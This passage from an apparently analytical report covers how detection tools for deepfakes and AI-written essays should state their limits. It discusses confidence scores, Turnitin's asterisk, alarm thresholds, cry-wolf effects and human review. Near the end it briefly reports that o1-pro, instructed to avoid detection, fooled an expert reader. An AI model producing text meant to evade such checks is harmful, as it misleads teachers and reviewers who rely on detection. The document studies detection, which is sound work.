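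Participants who saw the model's confidence score chose its answer significantly more often when the score was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see the score trusted the model about equally at all confidence levels. So the score improved the calibration of trust, by the usual definition, but final answers were no more accurate with it than without it.

The reason is probably that people and the model found the same cases hard. A user does best by following the tool whenever

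c > h,

where c is the tool's chance of being right in this case and h is the user's own. Knowing c improves decisions only if h is sometimes larger. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was ahead at every level of confidence. The best policy was to follow it always.

Suppose a deepfake detector is right about 95% of the videos to which it gives a high confidence score and 60% of the rest, and that there are equally many of each. A journalist who always follows it is right 77.5% of the time. If she can judge any video correctly 70% of the time by calling people who were there, she can raise her accuracy to 82.5% by following the detector when its score is high and relying on her calls when it isn't. Another journalist relies on his eyes and is right about 90% of the high-score videos but only 55% of the rest. The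 detector is more accurate than he is on both groups, so the score can't help him decide when to overrule it. An institution that displays scores should therefore make sure its staff have some other source of evidence when the score isn't high.

Zhang and colleagues also told half of their participants that the model did not use marital status, the most important item in the data, and that only the participants could see it. This did not significantly change how often people chose the model's answer. That was reasonable, because leaving out marital status reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. A description of the information a tool lacks is a poor guide to its limits unless it includes how the omission affects errors.

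Evidence is mixed on how much attention people pay to a tool's confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which the confidence attached to each prediction hardly affected trust, while the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected it much more. In another experiment it reviews, people made more accurate final decisions when the confidence shown was higher than the model's actual confidence. Inflating scores presumably helps only where people would otherwise overrule a tool that is better than they are, and it will also persuade them to follow the tool's mistakes.

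### Explanations of a flag

Many deepfake detectors highlight the part of a picture that led to a flag or describe it in words. These explanations mostly give users reasons to believe the flag, though they are easily mistaken for statements of the tool's limits. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using coloured bars that showed how much each item in the data had contributed to a prediction. The bars had no visible effect on whether people trusted the right predictions, but only nine people saw them.

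*Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) reports a similar result from a later, much larger study of deepfakes, an online experiment with a representative sample of 381 UK residents. Visual explanations made participants more accurate and increased their trust in the detector, but did not improve appropriate reliance, which broadly means following the tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accuracy can rise without better reliance because, if a tool is usually right, people become more accurate by following it more often, even if they also accept more of its errors. Zhang and colleagues noticed this pattern in an earlier study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Showing people the AI's accuracy or explanations made them accept its answers more often, both when it was right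 and when it was wrong.

Users may still like explanations. *LayLens* (2025) describes a system that simplifies technical explanations of deepfakes. Fifteen people each used it on ten images, and 80% said it had improved their confidence in detecting deepfakes in future. But all ten images were manipulated, so users could be right every time by believing every flag. Users found the simplified explanations significantly easier to understand, but not significantly more accurate. A buyer should ask whether an explanation helps users reject false flags, which can only be tested in a trial that includes authentic images wrongly flagged as manipulated.

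### Five ways to state a limit

The table compares the main forms that a statement of limits can take, with invented examples for an AI-text detector.

| Form | Example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "This tool can make mistakes." | How often, and on which essays |
| Error rate | "It flags 1 in 100 student-written essays." | The value of a flag, and whether this essay is typical |
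| Confidence score per case | "7 in 10 essays with this score are AI-written." | Whether the score holds for new kinds of text |
| Named condition of failure | "It is less reliable on answers under 300 words." | How much less, unless the statement adds a rate |
| Withheld result | "No result: text too short." | What the tool would have reported |

General disclaimers are the easiest to write and the least useful. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) had professional investigators with law enforcement experience test six free tools on images whose origin the investigators didn't know. Three were forensic tools, which look for traces of editing, and three were AI classifiers. The forensic tools caught most of the fakes but also flagged many authentic images, while the classifiers flagged few authentic images but missed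 many fakes. "This tool can make mistakes" is true of all six, but it doesn't tell users what they need to know, which is that a flag from a forensic tool is weak evidence that an image is fake, and the absence of a flag from a classifier is weak evidence that it is authentic.

A vague warning about the material doesn't seem to help much either. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people listened to 20 recordings and marked any parts they thought a machine had produced. Some had read that a hostile party was targeting the platform they were moderating, while the others had read that they were evaluating a groundbreaking technology. The warning had no overall effect on accuracy, and the people who got it spent about 22 seconds less on each recording. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the warning didn't describe what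 a synthetic voice sounds like, so it's hard to see how it could have helped people find one.

A definite warning can fail even when people believe it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), researchers told some participants that a video was fake before showing it, then asked about the guilt of the person in it. Most still relied on what they had seen, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this. If a flag on an essay works the same way, a note that it may be false won't fully remove the suspicion it creates. That is a reason to deal with unreliable flags before anyone sees them.

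Users can judge from an error rate how far to trust a tool in general, but they easily mistake it for the chance that a particular flag is wrong. A confidence score avoids this if someone has calibrated it on similar material, which is hard to do for fakes from a new generator. A warning that names a condition in which the tool is unreliable doesn't require a reliable score, but users must be able to recognise the condition. A teacher can easily check a text's length, but it is harder to know whether a student has used software that triggers the detector. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI-writing detection to universities, acknowledges that its detector will probably flag text from the generative features of Grammarly, a writing aid. But as Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) points out, most students can't easily tell where Grammarly's grammar checking ends and those features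 begin.

### Turnitin's asterisk

Turnitin also withholds some results. Its report gives the percentage of a document's text that its model judges to be AI-written, which is not the probability that the student used AI. Since July 2024, the report has shown an asterisk in place of any percentage above zero but below 20. The company's reason, as Mount Royal University quotes it, is "a higher incidence of false positives" in that range.

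In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 essays are students' own work and 100 contain AI-written text. The detector gives 45 of the 900 a percentage from 1 to 19 and five a higher one. Of the 100 with AI-written text, ten get a low percentage, 85 a high one and five get zero. If teachers treat every number above zero as a flag, 95 of the 145 flags are correct, or 66%. If an asterisk replaces each low percentage, 85 of the remaining 90 flags are correct, or 94%. However, ten essays with AI-written text are now among the 55 marked with an asterisk. The asterisk alone gives a teacher no good reason to pursue any of these essays, because 45 of the 55 are students' own work.

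Withholding a number works even when a teacher has overlooked the warning in the manual, and it spares her from having to ignore a figure she has already seen. Mount Royal University argues instead that when a company disclaims the most valuable use of its tool and withholds part of the output, a university that relies on the tool will find its position hard to defend on appeal. The disclaimer may well cause that difficulty, but withholding the numbers counts in Turnitin's favour, because a maker that knows some of its numbers are unreliable ought to remove them.

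The asterisk has other weaknesses. Because it isn't a zero, a suspicious teacher may read it as "some AI", which it should prevent. "No reliable result" would be clearer. Originality.ai's refusal to score some very short passages is easier to understand, because the teacher can see that the text is short. Withholding the low percentages may also suggest that Turnitin has vouched for the high ones, but it doesn't prevent false positives among them. The University of Waterloo, which dropped the detector in September 2025, cited internal tests in which it had labelled human-written text as 100% AI-generated. Turnitin's stated reason for the asterisk is based on how often the detector errs, not on how teachers interpret the symbol. A university could test their interpretation by showing staff the same essay with an asterisk, a zero and a 12%, and asking what they would do.

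### Rewriting "98% accurate"

Suppose a maker advertises that its AI-text detector is 98% accurate. A university tests it on 1,000 supervised student essays and 1,000 machine-written ones. The detector flags ten of the first group and 970 of the second, so it is right about 1,960 of 2,000 essays and the advertisement is true. A statement that teachers could use might read as follows, with all figures invented:

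> This detector flags essays that a language model may have written. In May 2026 we tested it on 1,000 essays that our students wrote under supervision and 1,000 that three language models wrote on the same topics. It flagged 10 of the students' essays and 970 of the others. If one essay in 10 handed in here is AI-written, about one flag in 12 is wrong, but if only one in 50 is, about one flag in three is wrong. We don't know the true share. An essay without a flag may still be AI-written. When we put AI-written essays through a rewriting program, the detector missed 400 of 1,000. On answers under 300 words, it flagged four times as many students by mistake, so we have switched it off for these. We have not tested it on essays in languages other than English, on essays that students have polished with grammar software, or on language models released since May 2026, so we don't know how reliable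 a flag is in those cases. The detector can't show how a student used AI, or whether the rules of your course allowed it.

The statement uses counts where it can because earlier research found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Zhang and colleagues gave the model's confidence as "times out of 10" for the same reason. The second paragraph includes the base-rate calculation so that teachers don't have to do it, and makes clear that the university doesn't know which base rate is correct. The third is for teachers who see no flag, since they have no other occasion to think about the tool's errors. The fifth is the easiest to leave out because it covers cases for which nobody has results to report, but the detector may be worst in those cases.

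Teachers should read this before they first use the detector. In Dzindolet and colleagues' study, participants trusted their aid before they had seen it work, and lost that trust when it made mistakes they couldn't explain. Few teachers will remember six paragraphs while marking, so each report also needs a short version. Next to a flag, it could be "Between 1 in 12 and 1 in 3 flags like this are wrong." Next to an essay without a flag, it could be "The detector misses many AI-written essays that someone has reworded." If the maker updates the detector or students move to a new language model, the university should withdraw the figures until it has repeated the test.

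The university could also test the statement by asking a few teachers how many of 100 flags they expect to be false, letting them read the statement, and asking again a week later. If they still answer "two", they probably remember the advertisement better than the statement.

### Unread warnings

One objection to warnings is that people don't read them. Turnitin tells universities that its detector "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student". According to Mount Royal University, Washington State University reported that its review boards had dismissed 33% of their cases about alleged AI use between 2023 and 2025 because a detector's report was the only supporting evidence. Some of these reports may have come from other detectors, but many staff had evidently either not seen any such warning or not acted on it. Erscoi and Kinnunen note that labels and warnings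 compete for attention with everything else on a screen.

This objection is strongest against disclaimers in the documentation. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots had the confidence information in front of them when they needed it, and withholding a result doesn't depend on users reading anything. Showing a warning only where it applies probably also helps. Teachers will soon stop noticing a sentence that appears next to every flag. If the detector has done badly on lab reports and the warning appears only on those, it gives a teacher information about the report she is marking.

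### Disuse

Another objection is that honest statements about limits will scare people away from good tools and leave them with their own judgement, which may be worse. People do overestimate their ability to recognise deepfakes. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants were on average 78% confident in their judgements of one set of videos and right about 66% of them. On a second set the figures were 77% and 64%. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults watched short clips of public figures. They recognised 72% of the deepfakes and wrongly called 21% of the real videos fake, and they were equally confident about deepfakes and real videos. A participant's judgement that a video was fake therefore raised the odds that it was fake by a factor of about 3.4. A flag from a detector that catches 90% of fakes and flags 1% of real videos raises the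 odds by a factor of 90. People who abandoned such a detector after reading a warning would lose most of their ability to spot fakes, and they would underestimate the loss because they overestimate their own ability.

Whether disuse is a mistake depends on who the users are and which tool they have. Rettinger and colleagues found that their investigators consistently outperformed all six free tools, so a warning that made them rely less on the tools would have helped. In an experiment with 400 people, *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) found that reliance on a deepfake detector varied with how risky people thought the decision was. The same statement of limits may therefore affect a picture editor differently from someone scrolling through a feed. Where possible, the statement should include how well people do without the tool. Employers can also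 train people to do better without it. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training made intelligence analysts better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images.

Failing to tell users about a tool's limits also causes disuse, but later, when they meet errors that nobody has explained, as Dzindolet and colleagues' participants did. Turnitin similarly warns that teachers who don't acknowledge that a false positive is possible will have more defensive and confrontational conversations with students.

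### Blame

The most serious objection to a warning is that it protects whoever issues it. Erscoi and Kinnunen observe that when deepfakes do harm, responsibility often shifts to users, who are faulted for not being sceptical enough. A detector's maker can use a disclaimer to shift responsibility in the same way. If a teacher wrongly accuses a student, the company can point out that it told her the detector might be wrong. But it didn't tell her which flags to doubt, and she can't inspect the evidence herself. One reason the University of British Columbia gave for not switching on Turnitin's detector was that its results "are not available to review".

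A warning should count as adequate only if a competent user could have acted differently because of it in the time she had. A notice that the detector is unreliable on short answers meets this standard, since a teacher can see how long an answer is. "May not always be accurate" does not, and neither does a warning about grammar software if the teacher cannot find out what software the student used. When a warning is inadequate, responsibility should stay with the maker and with the university that chose the tool, because they could have run more tests or withheld the result. The university should also give students the statement of limits, since an innocent student has more reason than anyone to read it closely and can use it in her defence.

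## Choosing how readily the tool raises a flag

The error rates in a statement of limits apply at one threshold. The maker or buyer who sets that threshold has to decide how many false flags to accept for each extra target the tool finds. The people who see the flags react to that choice, sometimes in ways that defeat its purpose.

### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory treats a tool's scores as two bell-shaped curves, the left one for cases without the target and the right one for cases with it. In the simplest version, both are normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between their centres in standard deviations, here called s (the usual symbol is d′), measures how well the tool separates targets from other cases. The tool flags cases that score above a threshold, drawn as a vertical line through both curves. The false positive rate is the share of the left-hand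 curve beyond the line, and the detection rate is the share of the right-hand curve beyond it. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both false positives and missed targets.

Suppose a bank's fraud screening has a separation of 3 and examines 10,000 payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. Legitimate payments score 0 on average and fraudulent ones score 3. If the bank wants a false positive rate of 1%, it must set the threshold at 2.33, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the average fraud score, so the tool catches 75% of the frauds.

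| False positive rate | Frauds caught, of 100 | False flags | Value of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 46 | 10 | 82% |
| 1% | 75 | 99 | 43% |
| 5% | 91 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 96 | 990 | 9% |

Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 5% catches 16 more frauds and adds 396 false flags, about 25 for each extra fraud. A better tool would help much more. With a separation of 4, the bank could catch 95 frauds at the 1% rate.

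Real scores seldom follow normal curves exactly, and the mismatch matters most at strict thresholds, where the estimated error rates depend on the thin ends of the curves. A buyer should therefore count errors on cases with known answers at each threshold it is considering, and use the curves only to understand the trade-off.

### Weighing the two errors

Let M be the extra cost of missing a target compared with catching it, and W the extra cost of a false flag compared with a correct silence. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, as before, the average cost of errors per case is

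b(1 − d)M + (1 − b)fW.

Lowering the threshold a little catches a few more targets and wrongly flags a few more cases. This is worth doing until the two effects balance, at the score where

likelihood ratio = (1 − b)W / (bM).

The likelihood ratio here is the height of the right-hand curve at that score divided by the height of the left-hand one. For two normal curves with equal spread, the best threshold t, measured from the centre of the left-hand curve, is

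t = s/2 + ln[(1 − b)W / (bM)] / s.

The threshold should be higher if targets are rarer or false flags do more harm. An equivalent rule is to flag a case whenever the probability that it contains the target exceeds W/(W + M), where W is the harm done by a false flag and M is the harm done by a missed target.

People who can't estimate what an error costs can use the formula backwards to find which costs would justify a given setting. In the bank's example, a false positive rate of 1% is best if a miss costs about 8 times as much as a false flag, and 5% is best if it costs about 64 times as much. The calculation also gives the chance that a payment only just over the threshold is fraudulent. At the 1% setting, that chance is 11%, although 43% of all flagged payments are fraudulent, and at the 5% setting it is 1.5%.

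False flags and misses often harm different people. A false flag on an essay harms the student who wrote it, while a miss is unfair to the students who did their own work. In breast screening, the same woman risks a needless biopsy from a false flag and a late diagnosis from a miss. The harms can also differ in severity. At a school gate, a false alarm delays a pupil by a minute or so, but a missed knife can lead to a pupil's death.

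Whoever sets the threshold may count only the costs they bear themselves. At the earlier costs of £4 for a review and £800 for an undetected fraud, the best threshold for the bank wrongly flags about 1,020 honest payments and catches 96 frauds. If each wrongly flagged customer also suffers £40 worth of inconvenience, the best threshold wrongly flags only 193 payments and catches 83 frauds. A bank that ignores this inconvenience would therefore hold up about five times as many honest payments as it should. Fear of blame can also lead to too many false alarms, because a stabbing makes the news and 500 needless bag searches usually don't.

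The formula also counts every false flag as equally harmful. In practice, the five-hundredth may do more harm than the first, because by then people may have stopped taking flags seriously.

### Compliance with flags and reliance on silence

Joachim Meyer argued in 2001 and 2004 that people respond to an alarm system in two distinct ways, compliance and reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), define compliance as the degree to which an alert causes someone to act, and reliance as how far people dare to go without precautions when there is no alert. Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it.

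In theory, how far a user complies with flags should depend only on how often flags are right, and how far she relies on the tool's silence should depend only on how often silence is right. When the bank in the example moves from a 1% to a 5% false positive rate, its clerks should become more doubtful about flagged payments, because the share of flags that are correct drops from 43% to 16%. They should worry less about unflagged payments, since these now include 9 frauds instead of 25.

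Early results seemed to fit this. In Dixon and Wickens's *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an alarm's help. When the alarm was unreliable, participants handled system failures worse if it tended to give false alarms. If it tended to miss failures, they did worse on the other tasks, presumably because they were checking the gauges themselves.

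*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a report that became a journal article the next year, tested the idea with many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each completed 80 scored trials, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. One group had no aid, and the others heard a synthetic voice when their aid detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms in the 40 normal trials. The third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Students with an imperfect aid knew beforehand which kind of error it made.

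The misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid raised an alarm, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as with the perfect aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to real failures, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an aid needed. They still responded to 93% of its true alarms, but they seem to have checked the gauge first.

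False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence. Since this aid never missed a failure, students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent and concentrated on the joystick. But their tracking was significantly worse than with the perfect aid, even in trials where no alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the aid as generally bad, without distinguishing between its errors. They also suggest that frequent alarms are distracting.

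Wiczorek and colleagues tried to remove the difference in how noticeable the errors were. Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before most grids they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and after every answer they learned whether they had been right. The accuracy of the green cue did not affect compliance with the red one. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students ignored the green cues, even though 90% of those were correct. When 95% of red cues were correct, students used the green cues.

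Both kinds of error were equally visible, so visibility alone can't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any sign that a tool is poor makes them check for themselves. That would be sensible if they didn't know how often the tool was right when it raised no flag, but it wastes effort when they can rely on the absence of a flag.

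These experiments support the view that false alarms can harm both responses, though they don't settle how often this happens at work. Dixon and colleagues had about eight students in each group, and their false-alarm-prone aid went off in four out of five normal trials. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots monitored air traffic while doing a tracking task. When the alerts produced four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied with them less but did better on both tasks than when the two errors were equally common. So users who doubt the flags from a tool with a lower threshold can still be better off than users who get fewer flags and more misses.

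### Crying wolf

Researchers use the term "cry wolf" effect when people ignore alarms or respond slowly because so many have been false. The term goes back to a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. In the laboratory, the effect depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm. Manzey and colleagues (2014) had participants run a simulated chemical plant while doing another task. When most alarms were false and participants could not check them, they ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even if this took some effort, but they ignored alarms again when the other task was more demanding.

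In air traffic control, a conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data around 495 real alerts and judged 45% of them false, with rates from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they had ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A companion paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that centres with more false alerts didn't have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

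This is good evidence that a false alarm rate near one half doesn't always produce a cry-wolf effect. But it came from only five facilities, which may have differed in other ways. Controllers also watch the aircraft on radar constantly, so they can usually tell quickly whether an alert is real, as Manzey's participants could when they had access to further information. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers complied less with alerts and more readily took the absence of an alert to mean there was no conflict. A teacher looking at a flagged essay has no similar way to check it, so her university can take little reassurance from the finding.

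Other records from air traffic control show much higher rates of useless alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of warnings about low altitude were nuisances in centres that handle aircraft between airports. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded, so the figures may include some real warnings that controllers overlooked.

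In an extreme case, a system covering upper airspace in West Africa generated 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts classified 313 of them as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). That is about one alert a day, so the problem was their accuracy more than their number. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have ignored both real alerts. The paper also warns that if false alerts sound the same as a system's other alarms, controllers may start to ignore those too, though the counts don't show whether this happened.

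Anyone lowering a threshold should therefore estimate how people will respond to the extra flags. In the bank's example, a false positive rate of 1% produces 174 flags, and clerks who review all of them find 75 frauds. A rate of 5% produces 586 flags. If the clerks then review only 80% of the flags, without knowing which are more likely to be fraud, they will find about 73 frauds, which is fewer than before and takes much more work.

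### Is there a minimum reliability?

Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse, because the timing and consequences of failures also matter, as do users' expectations. They collected estimates of the point where trust collapses from separate studies, which put it at 90% (Moray and colleagues), 70% (Kantowitz and colleagues, working with drivers) and 60% (Fox). These findings therefore don't give a buyer one number below which a tool isn't worth having.

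Wickens and Dixon (2007) asked when people perform worse with an aid than without one. Combining 35 results from 20 studies, they put the dividing line at about 70% reliability. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results, so a tool could still help below that line or do harm above it.

All these percentages measure overall accuracy, which is nearly useless for rare targets. With a false positive rate of 5%, the bank's tool classifies 95% of all payments correctly, well above every proposed minimum, yet 84% of its flags are false. Even when targets are common, two tools with the same overall accuracy can affect users differently. Dixon and colleagues' two imperfect aids, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses, were each right in 60% of trials. Only students using the aid prone to false alarms were significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings than students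 with no aid.

It makes more sense to compare the value of a flag with the effort of checking it, as in Moray's rule for when to check a silent system. If a check costs £4 and a fraud costs £800, the bank should check any flag with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being right. Only about 1 in 158 of the West African alerts was right, but even these were worth checking, because a glance at the radar takes seconds and a collision could kill hundreds of people. However, this calculation gives a minimum that assumes people keep checking, which they may not do after 100 false alerts in a row. To find out, a buyer has to try the tool with its own staff and compare their results with and without it.

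### Graded alarms

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, observe that people who lose trust in alarms with a single threshold either ignore them, which is unsafe, or check all of them when they can, which takes time from other work. A graded alarm, also known as a likelihood alarm, uses two or more thresholds to tell users how strong the evidence is. In the bank's example, thresholds at false positive rates of 0.1% and 5% would divide the payments like this:

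| Report | Payments | Frauds | Share that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 56 | 46 | 82% |
| Weak flag | 530 | 45 | 8% |
| No flag | 9,414 | 9 | 0.1% |

Suppose the clerks have time for 321 reviews. If they check every strong flag and half of the weak ones, they will find about 69 frauds. If all 586 flags looked alike, 321 reviews would find about 50. Sorting the payments by score and reviewing the top 321 would find about 85. A fraud department can do this because payments can wait in a queue, but a guard at a gate has to decide about each visitor as they arrive, so a graded alarm is more useful to him.

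Experiments moderately support graded alarms. In an early study by Sorkin and colleagues (1988), six students completed thousands of trials with two-level or four-level alarms while tracking a moving target. The four-level alarms helped only when the tracking was difficult, which fits the idea that they mainly help people divide their attention. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) cites research in which three-level alarms reduced the problems of two-level ones, and compares both with a four-level version. More levels convey more of the score, but users then have to learn how much weight to give each level.

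Grading doesn't guarantee that people will give a tool the weight it deserves. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment with an aid that had a separation of 3, the same as the bank's tool, and gave an estimate of its certainty with every judgement. Participants still used it poorly, and teams of a person and the aid were much less efficient than pairs of people. The best format may also depend on how good the tool is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, examined this by simulating subway security with ordinary alarms, graded alarms and automated decisions, each at three levels of reliability.

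The share of flags that are correct at each level also depends on the base rate. If fraud fell to 0.1% of payments, only about 32% of the bank's strong flags would be correct. The bank should therefore keep counting how many flags at each level are correct, and tell its clerks when the numbers change.

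## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Any useful threshold will produce some false flags, and institutions usually say that a person will examine each flag before they act on it. This helps only if the reviewer can tell false flags from correct ones. In experiments, some people could do this but many couldn't, and seeing the flag often made people worse at it.

### What a review adds

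At the error rates used earlier, the tool flags 189 of 10,000 cases, 90 correctly and 99 wrongly. Suppose a reviewer upholds 90% of the true flags and clears 80% of the false ones. These two rates are illustrative and don't come from any study. She upholds 81 true flags and about 20 false ones, so a flag she upholds is right 80% of the time, compared with 48% before review. She also dismisses nine true flags.

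If seeing the flag makes her more suspicious and she clears only 40% of the false flags, about 59 false findings remain, and an upheld flag is right 58% of the time. The two reviews look the same from outside, because a trained person has examined every case in both. But an innocent person who is flagged has a one in five chance of a wrong finding in the earlier review and three in five in this one.

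Review multiplies the odds that a flag is right by

u / (1 − k),

where u is the share of true flags that the reviewer upholds and k is the share of false flags that she clears. The factor is 4.5 in the better review and 1.5 in the worse one. If it is 1, review reduces the number of flags but leaves their value unchanged.

The reviewer's record on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to k, which describes her performance on the tool's false flags. Suppose she wrongly sees the target in 5% of the 9,900 cases that lack it, so she would make 495 mistakes if she examined them all. If her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, about five of them fall among the 99 false flags, and she clears the other 94. But if she makes the same mistakes as the tool, her 495 include all 99 false flags. She then upholds every one, even though she is still right about 95% of the cases without the target.

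Human review depends on the reviewer and the tool making different errors. Ideally, their errors are independent, meaning that among cases without the target, the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong about one the tool has flagged than about one it hasn't. Review can still help when the errors partly overlap, but it helps less as the overlap grows.

Human reviewers and detection tools make some of the same errors, partly because some cases, such as an honest student's essay full of stock phrases, mislead anyone who examines them. The tool's flag can also sway reviewers. Hiding the flag would prevent the errors it causes, but essays like this one would still mislead reviewers.

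### Different mistakes

People and deepfake detectors have often made different mistakes. *Deepfake detection* (2020) compared viewers with two algorithms on 120 videos, half of them fake, and the algorithms did poorly on fakes that people found very easy to spot. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh, Epstein and colleagues ran two online studies with 15,016 participants. The participants were about as accurate as the leading detection model but made different kinds of mistakes. When the researchers altered videos in ways that disrupt how people perceive faces, the participants did worse and the model was mostly unaffected. The participants were apparently using information about faces that the model didn't use.

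*Warning*, a study of speech deepfakes, found that automated detectors separated real from fake speech perfectly when the recordings resembled their training data. On unfamiliar recordings, the detectors often labeled real speech as fake, and their AUC was 25%, where guessing would give 50%. People had an AUC of about 74%. Although they misjudged a quarter of the clips, a reviewer with that accuracy would still be a valuable check on a detector used on material unlike its training data.

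*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a small but direct test on text. Five people who often write with language models judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written, without seeing any detector's verdict. The majority of the five was wrong about one article, which was AI-written. Pangram's standard detector wrongly flagged three of the human articles and missed three of the AI-written ones. The majority and the detector were never wrong about the same article. Seven errors are too few to estimate the overlap reliably, but for review to be useful, people need to be right about articles that the detector gets wrong, as they were here.

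People and detectors can have trouble with the same kinds of fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested listeners and a detector on speech from 138 synthesis systems. Both had trouble with systems built like language models, which generate speech piece by piece. Listeners recognised 66% of these fakes, compared with 71% of all fakes, and the detector recognised 84%, its lowest figure for any type of system. Müller and Choong suggest sending recordings to people when the detector is uncertain. This may help on average, but some of those recordings will be difficult for people too.

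### How well people do alone

Unaided accuracy is often low. Müller and Choong cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, in which people recognised deepfakes with an average accuracy of 55.5%. Expectations also matter, and reviewers at least know that they are looking for something. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who were not looking for deepfakes were right 51% of the time, 15 percentage points below Groh and colleagues' participants, who knew what to look for.

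Russell and colleagues also tested four people who never used language models for writing. They caught 57% of the AI-written articles but also labelled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI, which is little better than guessing. On the same 60 articles, the five experts individually caught an average of 93% of the AI-written articles and misjudged 3% of the human-written ones. Yet the non-users were not much less confident, averaging 4.0 out of 5 against the experts' 4.4. They treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite was true.

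Müller and Choong repeated a 2021 online listening game in which people judged whether speech recordings were real or fake. In the new version, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements. Accuracy on fake recordings hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, which means listeners called more than a third of them fake.

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical and are no worse at hearing the traces of synthesis. The figures suggest that listeners did become more suspicious, but that the task also became harder. If only their suspicion had increased, they would have caught more fakes, as a detector does when someone lowers its threshold, but they caught slightly fewer. In signal detection terms, the separation between real and fake fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. The players were volunteers, and the two games used different recordings,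 including some real speech from a collection that didn't exist in 2021, so part of the drop may come from the material and not from a change in attitudes.

The table applies these rates to the same 90 true and 99 false flags, assuming that reviewers do as well on the tool's flags as they did in the experiments.

| Reviewer | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Value of an upheld flag |
|---|---|---|---|
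| None | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Illustrative, unaffected by the flag | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Illustrative, swayed by the flag | 81 | 59 | 58% |
| One reader who doesn't write with AI | 51 | 51 | 50% |
| One reader who often writes with AI | 83 | 3 | 96% |
| One listener, 2021 | 66 | 27 | 71% |
| One listener, 2026 | 64 | 36 | 64% |

The assumption is generous, because it requires the reviewers' errors to be independent of the tool's. Even so, the readers without experience of AI writing add almost nothing, because they dismiss nearly half of the flags almost at random.

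The row for experienced readers shows what skilled reviewers can achieve, but it comes from the easiest of five sets of articles, and skill can go out of date. One expert caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17% when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none when o1-pro also had instructions on how to avoid detection. This expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The other four experts outvoted this one, but a student whose essay goes to a single reviewer has no such protection. The models in this test date from 2024, so the same readers might not do as well today.

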